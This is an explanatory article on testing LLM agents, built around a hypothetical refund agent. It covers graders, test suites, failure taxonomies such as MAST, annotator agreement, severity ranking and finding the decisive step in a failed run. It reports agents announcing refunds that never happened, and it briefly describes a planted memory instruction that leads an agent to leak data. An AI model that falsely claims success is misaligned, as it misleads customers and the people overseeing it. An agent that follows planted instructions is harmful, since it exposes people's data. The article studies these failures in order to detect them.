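# Finding, classifying and tracking the failures of LLM agents, and using them in release decisions

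## What an agent evaluation consists of

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it act. The model reads the current state and picks an action, such as querying a database or sending an email. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness also supplies the model with its prompts, tools and memory.

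An agent evaluation tests the two together. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe such evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools, over many turns of action and feedback, to solve problems like debugging software. The team that runs an agent needs these evaluations to learn how it fails, whether a new version fails differently, and whether that version is fit to release.

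### Why an agent is harder to test than an answer

To test a single answer, a tester asks a question and checks the reply. An agent may take fifty steps before it finishes, and some of those steps have real-world effects. A reader can ignore a wrong answer, but if an agent sends a refund to the wrong card, the money has left the company's account before anyone looks at the record.

An agent's early mistakes can also affect its later steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent that misreads its instruction at the first step and continues from that misreading, with no visible sign of trouble until it enters an endless loop. In a long run, according to the paper, a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50. Ordinary software often stops with an error message near the fault, whereas an agent can continue to a fluent but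 wrong conclusion. There is also often no single correct output to compare against, because two replies with different wording, reached by different steps, may both be acceptable.

The same input can also lead to different results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on a standard set of 500 software problems, repeating each set-up ten times. The share of problems solved in a single pass through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Results still varied when the model's temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, because the systems that serve the models introduce small differences. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended up using different strategies. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more.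 In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Because a single pass or fail is weak evidence about an agent, testers run each task several times.

The harness also affects the score, sometimes more than the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model, at the same reasoning setting, scored 62.7% in a plain harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Wiedmann and colleagues found something similar on four scientific tasks, where the information the agent received at the start affected its score more than the size of the model or the time allowed. About 54%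 of the variation in their scores came from rerunning an identical configuration, which agrees with the coding results. Because a score belongs to a particular model in a particular harness, a team that tests in a different harness from the one its customers use is testing a different agent.

### One refund request from start to finish

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, names the parts of an evaluation. This section illustrates them with a hypothetical agent that handles refunds for an online retailer. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $64 back.

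The **task** is the test case built from this request. It specifies the customer's message, the facts that a second language model will use when it plays the customer, and the initial state of the retailer's test database. In that database, the kettle was delivered six days ago, was paid for by card, and has not been refunded. The task also specifies the success criterion, which here is one processed refund of $64 against that order. A **trial** is one attempt at the task. The **test harness** is the software that sets up the database, starts the agent, records what happens and collects the scores. It is separate from the agent's own harness, which is deployed with the agent.

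In the first trial, the agent confirms the customer's identity, looks up the order and reads the refund policy, which allows refunds of up to $100 without a manager's approval. It calls the refund tool, receives a confirmation number, tells the customer and closes the ticket. The **transcript** is the full record of the trial, including every message, tool call and result, and any recorded reasoning. Papers also call it a trace or trajectory. The **outcome** is the state of the database afterwards, which now includes a $64 refund. A **grader** scores the transcript or the outcome, and can be a few lines of code, another model or a person.

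The test harness then restores the database and runs a second trial. Without the reset, a refund left over from the first trial would make the second look like a success whatever the agent did. In the second trial, the agent leaves the payment reference out of its call to the refund tool, so the tool returns an error and creates no refund. The agent still tells the customer that her $64 refund has been processed, then closes the ticket. The database contains no refund, but anyone who read only the conversation would count this as good service.

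In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and measures how often it happened in 9,876 published runs by agents from eight model families. The runs were on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks scored by comparing the final state of the environment with the required one. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming completion. These made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, or about one in ten of all runs in those two settings, but only 3% of failures in telecom. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the state independently, which may explain the difference, but one such setting can't establish that. Advani classified the runs by matching phrases in the agent's last message. This method is crude, but its labels agreed with a human reader's in 91.5% of the 200 cases he checked.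 A team with a refund agent can detect false success by checking the database for the refund.

### Code, model and human graders

Code can check the database, but the database doesn't record other qualities of the kettle conversation, such as whether the reply made sense to an annoyed customer. Anthropic's guide distinguishes three kinds of grader, and each is useful for the refund task.

| Grader | What it checks in the refund task | Good for | Weak point |
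|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A processed refund of $64 exists; the agent confirmed the customer's identity | Definite facts, checked quickly, cheaply and the same way every time | Rejects valid results that its writer did not foresee |
| Model (an LLM judge) | The reply explains the decision clearly and suits an annoyed customer | Free wording and open-ended work, in large volumes | Verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against people |
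| Human | The policy really covers this case; the LLM judge's marks are right | Expert judgement, and setting the standard for the LLM judge | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using a model where the task needs one, and using people mainly to validate the other graders. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, divides grading in much the same way. Code reads the state of the environment, and an LLM judge scores only what code cannot compute. To audit the judge, two human reviewers independently label each sampled item using the judge's scoring guide, and a third settles their disagreements.

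An LLM judge is a poor substitute for the database check. It usually receives only the transcript, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that such a judge cannot fetch the missing evidence. Advani found that the judges he tested relied on confident closing messages, so they misjudged the runs where the agent's claim was false. One proposed solution is a judge that runs its own checks, but a team has little need for one when a simple query can check the result.

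How the team combines its graders can matter as much as which graders it chooses. Suppose the refund task has four, modelled on a sample task in Anthropic's guide: a check that the refund exists, a check that the agent called the identity and refund tools with an amount of at most $100, a limit of ten turns, and an LLM judge for tone and clarity. The second trial fails the first check but passes the other three, because the agent did call the refund tool and was brief and polite. The trial passes if the team averages the four with equal weights and sets the pass mark at 75%, but fails if every grader must pass. Anthropic's guide allows either scheme and favours partial credit for tasks with several components, since an agent that identifies the problem but fails to complete the refund is better than one that fails at once. Partial credit is a good way to see progress during development, but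 it makes no sense for judging whether the customer got her money. For that purpose, a trial without a refund should fail regardless of its other scores.

Published advice differs somewhat on whether to grade the route an agent takes. Anthropic's guide advises against checking that an agent took particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not think of. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), engineers at Google, put more weight on small checks of intermediate behaviour, such as whether an agent asked about today's weather calls the search tool rather than answering from memory. They argue that a failed check of one behaviour shows the team why an overall score dropped, which the score alone does not show. They also advise against rigid sequences on complex tasks, so they partly agree with Anthropic.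 A sensible rule for the refund agent is to check a step when skipping it would be wrong even if the outcome were right. Confirming the customer's identity is such a step, because the database would look correct even if the agent refunded the right amount to someone it had never identified. Whether the agent reads the policy or the order record first does not need checking.

Practice differs from the advice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents that were in service or on trial. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation methods, 74% used human checking, 52% an LLM judge and 42% rules in code. Most of these agents did work, such as customer support or compliance, where simple rules miss much of what matters. The percentages are only a rough guide because the sample is small, leans towards the researchers' professional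 networks and dates from 2025. A refund agent is easier to evaluate because its most important result is a row in a table, whereas an agent that prepares insurance paperwork may get no comparable signal until a claim fails months later.

### Capability suites and regression suites

A suite is a set of tasks that a team runs together. A capability suite holds tasks that the agent still often fails, so its pass rate should start low and leave room to see improvement. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent already handles, and the team reruns it after every change. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop means that something has broken. Mullen and Gunderman think the main purpose of a suite is to show that a new prompt, tool or model has not made the agent worse.

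Tasks move from the first kind to the second as the agent improves, which Anthropic's guide calls graduating. Suppose the retailer's agent struggles when a customer paid with two cards and the refund has to go back to both. The team writes a task for this case, and the agent passes three trials in ten. After the engineers rewrite the description of the refund tool, it passes ten in ten. The task can no longer measure improvement, so the team moves it to the regression suite to check that the agent keeps this ability. One reason to keep running the task is that ten passes don't establish that the agent is fully reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would pass ten in a row about one time in twenty.

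Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because changes to an agent early in development tend to have large effects that a small suite can detect. It also advises starting early, while product requirements still translate easily into tests. Mullen and Gunderman would wait until the agent is good enough for its own developers to use in their daily work. Waiting suits a coding tool whose developers are also its users. Starting early better suits a retailer's refund agent, because the staff can't test it through their own daily use and they know what a correct refund looks like before they write any code. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75% had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring.

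### The working cycle and the refund example

Anthropic's guide and the deployment checklist that Huo and colleagues propose both describe evaluation as continuing work. The team runs the suite, with several trials per task, and reads the transcripts, because only reading them shows whether the agent failed or the grader scored it wrongly. It then classifies the failures to learn which kinds occur and how often, and compares the new version with the old one on each kind. It uses these results to decide whether to release, restrict or hold back the new version. Once a version is in service, the team monitors real conversations for failures that the suite did not contain, and adds each one it finds to the suite as a new task for the next run.

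Version A of the invented retailer's refund agent is in service. Version B puts a newer model in the same harness, and the team must decide whether to release it. The suite has 200 tasks like the one about the kettle, each with a customer's request, a starting database and a criterion of success. Some tasks should end in a refund, and others in a refusal or a handover to staff. If every customer in the suite deserved a refund, an agent that pays everyone would score well. The team also tracks 14 failure modes, which are recurring kinds of error that it has named and can count. They include announcing a refund that does not exist, refunding the wrong order, exceeding the $100 limit, skipping the identity check and refusing a valid claim.

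The pass rate alone would not be enough to choose between the versions, because it doesn't reflect how serious the failures are. A and B could each pass 180 of the 200 tasks, but A's 20 failures might be mostly needless handovers, which take the staff a few minutes each, while B's might be mostly refunds that the agent announced but never made, which the customers would discover on their next card statement.

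## Sorting failures into types

The retailer would do better to build its list of failure modes from transcripts than from what its team expects to go wrong. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a scoring guide from such expectations before anyone has looked at the data. The expected failures may hardly ever occur, and the list may leave out common ones. To build the list from transcripts, the retailer can use a method that practitioners adapted from qualitative social research.

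### From free notes to definitions

The first three steps below follow the advice for product teams in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025). The other four are common in research, where several people have to apply the same list and get the same results.

1. Collect a varied sample of transcripts. The retailer takes 100 of version A's conversations, with different products, payment methods and lengths.
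2. Read each transcript and write down, in free words, what went wrong. Someone who knows the work should do this, so the retailer asks an experienced member of its refunds desk rather than an engineer. A typical note is "says the money is on its way, but the refund tool returned an error".
3. Group the notes that describe similar failures, name each group, and count the transcripts in it.
4. Define each group in writing, with rules for what belongs in it and what does not.
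5. Give two or more people the definitions and a fresh set of transcripts, and have them label the set without consulting each other.
6. Measure how far their labels agree, separately for each failure mode.
7. Discuss the disagreements, revise the definitions, and label another fresh set, until the labels agree well enough to be worth counting.

The definitions need the most care. For the failure in the kettle trial, where the agent announced a refund that did not exist, the definition might cover trials in which the agent says it has made a refund but the database holds none for that order at the end of the trial. It would exclude trials in which the agent says only that it has requested a refund, and trials in which a refund exists but the amount is wrong, which is a separate mode. It would also exclude trials in which the refund tool returned a confirmation number and the payment failed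 afterwards, because the agent could not have known. Few people would think of these exclusions in advance. They are usually found when two annotators label the same transcript differently and work out why.

A sample chosen to discover failures may not show how common they are. Husain and Shankar suggest that, after a person has annotated the first 30 transcripts, an AI agent should search the rest for likely instances of the failures described so far. This finds more examples quickly, but it also overrepresents those failures in the sample. If 20 of the 100 transcripts in such a sample show a false announcement, the retailer can't conclude that 20% of its conversations do. It has to label a random sample to estimate prevalence.

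The team should also read successful runs, because failed runs alone cannot show which errors are more common in failures than in successes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several language models exchange answers over multiple rounds (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*). They built their list of failure modes from 3,211 failed debates, then labelled 500 successful ones using a model that was not given the outcomes. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of successes and 35% of failures, so finding it in a failed debate does little to explain the failure. Persistent wrong framing, where the group keeps working from a mistaken view of the question, appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures.

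Husain and Shankar advise reading transcripts until saturation, when new ones stop revealing failure modes or changing the existing ones. They suggest a pool of about 100 varied transcripts as a guide. That many should give the retailer a usable but incomplete list of failure modes. A mode that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 random transcripts, but one that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 63% chance. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each mode that the team later wants an LLM judge to detect automatically.

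### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators check 100 transcripts for false announcements, with these results.

| | Second annotator marks it | Second annotator does not |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks it | 12 | 5 |
| First annotator does not | 5 | 78 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But most transcripts don't show the failure, so two people who marked transcripts at random, and only occasionally, would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

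κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each annotator marked 17 of the 100 transcripts. If each had chosen at random, both would have marked 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9% of the transcripts and both would have left 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% unmarked. Chance agreement is therefore 71.8%. Observed agreement was 90%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

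Kappa falls further when the failure is rarer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with the same 90% agreement. Two annotators agree on 85 cases of one kind and 5 of the other, and disagree on the remaining 10, five in each direction. Chance agreement is then 82%, and kappa is only about 0.44. If neither annotator marks the failure in any transcript, they agree completely but kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. To test a definition of a rare failure, the team has to include enough transcripts that show it.

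It also helps to look at the marked transcripts alone. In the table, 22 transcripts were marked by at least one annotator, but only 12 (55%) were marked by both. Version A therefore has between 12 and 22 false announcements, depending on which annotator the retailer believes in each disputed case. If version B produces 16, the team will have to improve the definition before it can tell whether B is better or worse than A.

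### MAST and what it showed about IT agents

The best-documented use of this procedure on agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. To build it, Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems working on programming or mathematics (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines. Six experts read them without a predefined list of failure types, each spending over 20 hours, until they found no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled five transcripts at a time, and after each round they settled disagreements by rewriting, adding, merging or removing failure modes. After three rounds and about ten hours of discussion, their agreement reached an average kappa of 0.88. The final list has 14 modes in three categories.

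| Category | Failure modes, with their share of all labels |
|---|---|
| System design issues (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the agent's role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting at odds with the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
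| Task verification (24%) | Verifying incorrectly (9.1%), verifying partly or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

The shares come from 1,642 transcripts labelled by an LLM that the researchers had tuned to agree with human experts (kappa 0.77). The human kappa of 0.88 comes from only 15 transcripts, labelled by people who had worked out the definitions together. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build the list, which is a better guide to how a newcomer might do. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that the list covers every failure.

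In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (February 2026), Sebin, Jha and colleagues used MAST to label 310 transcripts from ITBench, a set of tasks in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. The transcripts came from one agent running on three models. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash (the strongest of the three), 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers conclude that a stronger model's failures are more isolated and so easier to fix. That may be right, but they did not adjust their count for the length of the runs, and a longer run gives the agent more chances to make errors.

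The labels separated problems that a success rate would have merged. GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history in 24% of its runs, Kimi-K2 in 7% and Gemini-3-Flash in none, so a better memory mechanism would help GPT-OSS-120B most and Gemini-3-Flash not at all. Gemini-3-Flash tended to settle on an answer before checking it, so Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require evidence, such as a cleared alert, before it lets the agent finish. They also found that Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs. MAST counts repetition as a failure, but it can be reasonable, as when an engineer checks the same reading several times to see whether a repair has worked.

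This led them to divide the modes into fatal ones, which mostly appear in failed runs, and recoverable ones. The idea is useful, but they don't apply it consistently. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure but list it as recoverable. Even a consistent division would show only that a mode and failure occur together. An agent may repeat steps because it is already lost, in which case stopping the repetition would not make the run succeed.

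### One label or several, and symptom or cause

The kettle trial that ended without a refund contains at least three errors: the missing payment reference, the ignored error message and the false announcement. Annotators have to decide whether to record all three.

Some published schemes allow several labels per run, and others allow only one. *MAD*, the dataset of transcripts labelled with MAST, marks each of 14 failure modes as present or absent in every run, and one of its programming runs has at least nine marked present. AgentRx, a set of 115 failed runs, assigns each run one of nine categories. A single label makes the totals easy to read but discards most of what the annotator saw. Several labels keep that information, but one early mistake may then be counted as many separate problems. In Jarmak's example, one planning error leads to four visible defects.

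The retailer can avoid most of the trouble by recording a yes or no for each mode and noting which failure came first. A run in which the agent repeats a step thirty times then counts once under repetition, so long runs don't dominate the totals. The team must also say whether its percentages are shares of runs or of labels. If 20 failed runs receive 34 labels and 10 of the runs contain a false announcement, that mode accounts for 50% of the failed runs but 29% of the labels. The MAST percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels. Repeated steps account for 15.7% of those labels, which does not mean that 15.7% of runs repeated steps.

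Annotators can usually agree on what an agent did, but they often have to guess why. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), a practitioner's guide, therefore recommends recording the observed behaviour, not root causes. MAST, for example, has three separate modes for cases where an agent lacks information it needs: another agent withheld it, the agent itself ignored it, or the harness dropped it from the conversation history. Each needs a different repair, but the visible behaviour can be much the same.

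A failure's consequence should have its own label. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) records the kind of mistake separately from its impact, because the same mistake can do very different amounts of harm. If the refund agent passes the wrong payment reference to its tool, the tool may reject the call, which delays the refund by a few seconds, or it may pay a stranger. The retailer can use separate columns for the observed behaviour, the consequence and the suspected cause, which can stay blank until somebody has investigated.

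### A fixed list or a local one

The retailer could avoid most of this work by adopting MAST unchanged. A fixed list is ready on the first day and allows comparisons between systems. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a single failure taxonomy across seven benchmarks so that it could compare the failure profiles of different models. If each benchmark had kept its own list, two profiles might have differed only because the lists did.

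A fixed list can also cover failures that have never happened to the team using it. Microsoft's AI Red Team built its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* from its attacks on the company's own AI systems, reviews by other teams in the company and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidential data, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones, such as bias, that agents make more serious. In its worked example, an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent later recalls it and leaks data. The retailer could read thousands of ordinary refund conversations without finding this kind of failure. Microsoft recommends using the taxonomy to design agents and plan attacks on them before launch. It complements a list built from transcripts,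 which is better for counting the failures that actually happen.

A fixed list of failure types may not fit the system being studied. Several of MAST's modes describe interactions between agents, so they don't apply to the refund agent, which works alone. Refunding more than $100 and skipping the identity check would probably both count as disobeying the task's requirements, but the retailer needs to know which one occurred. MAST doesn't always fit multi-agent systems either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures by groups of forecasting agents to MAST's modes. Two fitted, but the third, in which the agents' estimates settled on a midpoint, did not match any single mode.

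*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), from the MAST group, describes a way to produce local lists automatically. The method is now called AdaMAST, though the abstract of the conference version calls it ATLAS. An LLM reads a system's own transcripts and proposes 15 to 30 failure modes, with no handwritten entries. It groups them by whether the repair would be made in the harness, in a particular agent's role, or in the knowledge the task requires. Four LLM annotators then label transcripts set aside for this purpose. AdaMAST accepts the list once their average kappa reaches 0.75 and the list covers enough of the failures. Otherwise, it edits the list and tries again. This test shows that the annotators apply the list consistently, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

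A test of whether the lists made sense to people used TRAIL, a set of 117 transcripts that four software engineers had labelled with a handmade list of 20 categories. A panel of LLM annotators agreed more closely with the engineers when it used the ATLAS list (kappa 0.68) than when it used the handmade one (0.52). A more elaborate labelling procedure raised the ATLAS figure to 0.725. This is fairly strong evidence against Husain's view that a team should not ask an LLM to invent its list. However, the comparison covers only broad areas of failure, and a refunds expert would still notice distinctions that matter to the retailer but that a general-purpose model would miss.

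Lists of failure modes made for different kinds of work had little in common. Across six domains, the average overlap between two lists was 0.14, measured as the number of shared modes divided by the number of different modes in both lists together. Two lists of 20 modes with five in common would have about this much overlap. Mapping the modes onto a common set of broad failure families raised the overlap to 0.50.

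Whether a better-fitting list makes a better agent is less clear. In one experiment, coding agents paused at intervals to check their own work against a list of failures. With one harness, the agent solved 35 of 50 problems using the ATLAS list and 34 using MAST. With another, it succeeded in 70.7% of 150 attempts using ATLAS and 67.3% using MAST. Repeated runs of an identical coding agent can differ by this much, so for self-checking, most of the benefit seems to come from having any reasonable list. ATLAS had a somewhat larger advantage, of 4.5 and 3.4 points in the two settings that left room to improve, when an LLM used the lists to choose the best of five attempts at a task.

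The retailer should probably keep its own specific modes and assign each one to a broad family that other teams also use. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) offers a possible set of families. It groups the errors reported in 27 papers, covering 19 benchmarks, into six clusters: faulty tool calls, failures of planning or of keeping to constraints, decline over long runs as material accumulates in the model's context, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and problems with the measurement itself. Every team's list should include measurement problems, because otherwise annotators will blame the agent for a broken test database or an unfair grader. The refund agent's missing payment reference would go under faulty tool calls. The retailer could then compare its rate of faulty tool calls with other teams' rates, while keeping the detail it needs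 to fix the problem.

### When too many failures are "other"

Every list of failure types needs one for real failures that match none of the other definitions. Without it, annotators will force a new type of failure into the nearest existing one, and LLM annotators may do the same. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri removed the list of labels from their prompts and let models describe errors freely, the models' agreement with the reference labels changed substantially. This is only weak evidence that listing the labels influences the answers, because the test items were synthetic and no person had checked the reference labels.

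The size of the "other" class shows whether the list still fits. Say the retailer labels 200 failed conversations each month, and "other" accounts for 8 in March and 30 in June. The team should reread those 30 and group them, as it did when it first built the list. It may find that in 22 of them the agent offered store credit to customers entitled to cash, because of a confusing new policy document. The team would then add this to the list as a new failure mode. Pitre and colleagues built their list in the same way, by treating errors that fitted no category as gaps in the list and grouping them into new categories.

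Annotators may stretch the definitions to fit errors the list doesn't cover, so a small "other" class doesn't prove that the list is complete. Pitre and colleagues checked for this by asking people who had not seen the list to describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the specific labels and 98.1% fitted a broad category. The retailer could repeat this check every few months with a new member of staff. Failure modes can also disappear. While one system was being improved with ATLAS, 12 of its 28 failure modes stopped appearing. Whenever the list changes, the team should relabel a sample of old transcripts with the new list, or it may mistake a change in the definitions for a change in the agent.

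### Ranking failures by severity

Counts show which failures are common, but a team with limited time also needs to know which matter most. Manufacturers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for this. In the classical version, described in lecture notes from Florida International University (2012), a small team lists the ways a design or process could fail, the effects and causes of each failure, and ways to prevent each cause. The team then rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. It multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

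The retailer might rate two of its failure modes like this.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund to someone whose identity it never confirmed | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Hands a simple request over to staff | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The two numbers are equal, although one failure gives a customer's money to a stranger and the other wastes a few minutes of an employee's time. Multiplying the ratings can make frequent small harms score as high as rare large ones, and nobody chose that trade-off. The ratings are also only rankings, so an occurrence rating of 6 may not mean three times as many failures as a rating of 2, and the product has no clear meaning. Quality Digest (2020) gives a starker example from manufacturing, in which two failures both score 240 but one could kill a customer and the other would only annoy them.

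The car industry had recognised the problem by 2008, when the fourth edition of the FMEA manual from AIAG, an American industry group, advised against using the risk priority number as the main measure of risk (AIAG, 2008). Under the older approach, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its number. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, published a new handbook that replaces the number with an "action priority" (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, 2023). Instead of multiplying its three ratings, the team looks them up in a table, which gives a high, medium or low priority for action. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021) added the same method to its own FMEA standard.

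An agent team can follow the same order without the full table. The retailer could give immediate attention to any failure that pays the wrong person or exposes a customer's data, however rare it is. It could then rank the remaining modes by how often they appear in a random sample, and when two are about equally common, put the one that is harder to detect first. Severity has to come first partly because a sample gives so little information about rare events. If the retailer finds no refunds to strangers in 100 random transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At 10,000 refund requests a month, that would be 300 payments to the wrong people.

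## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once the retailer has decided which failure mode to work on first, it needs to know where in a run that failure begins. This is often earlier than the step where the failure becomes visible, because later steps build on the agent's early mistakes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one of its examples, a browsing agent's wrong click at step 12 takes it to an irrelevant page, and it spends the later steps trying to recover. Those failed recovery attempts can look worse than the original click.

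### A misread policy and a wrong payment

Suppose a customer wants to return a $90 coffee machine. She has opened it and it works, but she doesn't like it. The retailer refunds faulty goods in full and opened goods less 15%, so she should get $76.50.

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the customer's request |
| 2 | Opens the refund policy |
| 3 | Notes, wrongly, that opened goods get a full refund |
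| 4 | Asks for the order number and postcode |
| 5 | Confirms the customer's identity |
| 6 | Looks up the order and finds a price of $90, paid by card |
| 7 | Asks about the machine's condition and learns that it works |
| 8 | Checks that the order has no earlier refund |
| 9 | Fills in the refund form and ignores a warning that the deduction for opened goods is missing |
| 10 | Tells the customer that she will receive $90 |
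| 11 | Calls the refund tool, which pays $90 to her card |
| 12 | Closes the ticket |

A database check finds the wrong payment at step 11, eight steps after the misreading. An engineer who looked only at the payment might make the refund tool reject wrong amounts. That would stop the overpayment, but the agent would still promise customers too much at step 10.

### Three definitions of the decisive error

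*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) gave the definition that much later work uses. An error at step *t* is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with step *t* corrected. If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts. In the refund run, correcting any one of steps 3, 9 and 11 would have led to the right payment, so the decisive error is at step 3.

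*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) instead looks for the first unrecoverable failure. The agent could still have recovered at step 9 by acting on the warning, or at step 10 by telling the customer the right amount. After step 11 the money has gone and the agent has no tool for taking it back, so on a strict reading of the definition, step 11 is the first unrecoverable failure.

But their instructions to annotators are looser. They ask for the earliest failure from which the agent *does not* recover, and the agent never recovered from its misreading at step 3. A team that adopts this definition should say whether "unrecoverable" means that the agent could not recover or only that it did not. Even the looser definition can give a different step from Zhang and colleagues' definition when an agent repairs an early mistake and then fails for another reason. Barke and colleagues describe a run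 in which the agent in charge got past the labelled error by handing the work to a different agent. The run was lost only later, after an invented file path.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, choose the failure whose effects best explain the bad outcome, even if it was not the first. They point out that a single chain of errors can start at one step, become visible at another and settle the result at a third. In many of their method's apparent mistakes, it had chosen a later step in the same chain as the labelled one.

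The right definition depends on the repair. If the retailer wants to stop the agent misreading the policy, step 3 is the one to examine. A check at step 11, just before payment, would catch a wrong amount whatever had caused it. The retailer can record both steps.

### Judges that read the transcript

Zhang and colleagues also published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems working on real-world questions. An algorithm assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and the longest has 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

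The researchers then tested three ways for an LLM judge, GPT-4o in the main experiments, to find the error. The judge can read the whole transcript at once, or it can read step by step and stop at the first step it considers wrong. It can also do a binary search, repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining transcript contains the error until one step is left.

Judges that read the whole transcript identified the responsible agent most often (53.5%), while those that read step by step found the exact step most often, though only 14.2% of the time. Searching by repeatedly halving the transcript came between the two on both measures. A judge that sees the whole transcript can compare the agents' contributions but has trouble picking out one step from a long text. On the short runs, it chose the right step less often than random guessing would have. A step-by-step judge can focus on one decision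 at a time, but it must assess each one before seeing the consequences, and it used about five times as many tokens on the Magentic-One runs. On runs of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

Changing the judge's model has not helped much. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the whole-transcript method, run with each of three models on all 184 runs, found the responsible agent about 62% of the time and the exact step 15% to 18% of the time.

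Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs in *DoVer* and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those 14 runs, the agents made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the low scores largely to benchmarks that accept only one answer.

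The labels can also miss failures that start outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 25 Magentic-One runs in which a content filter blocked a call to the model and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In all 25 runs, the labeled cause of failure is one of the agents.

### Checking constraints at each step

Barke and colleagues' method, AgentRx, gives the judge more evidence. An LLM first writes constraints based on the tool descriptions and the policy, if there is one, then adds more as it works through the run. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. For the refund agent, one constraint might apply whenever the agent refunds opened, working goods, and require the refund to be 85% of the price. Code checks the constraints that it can, and an LLM checks the rest. The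 judge then receives a list of violations, with the evidence for each, and chooses the first step that is enough to explain the failure.

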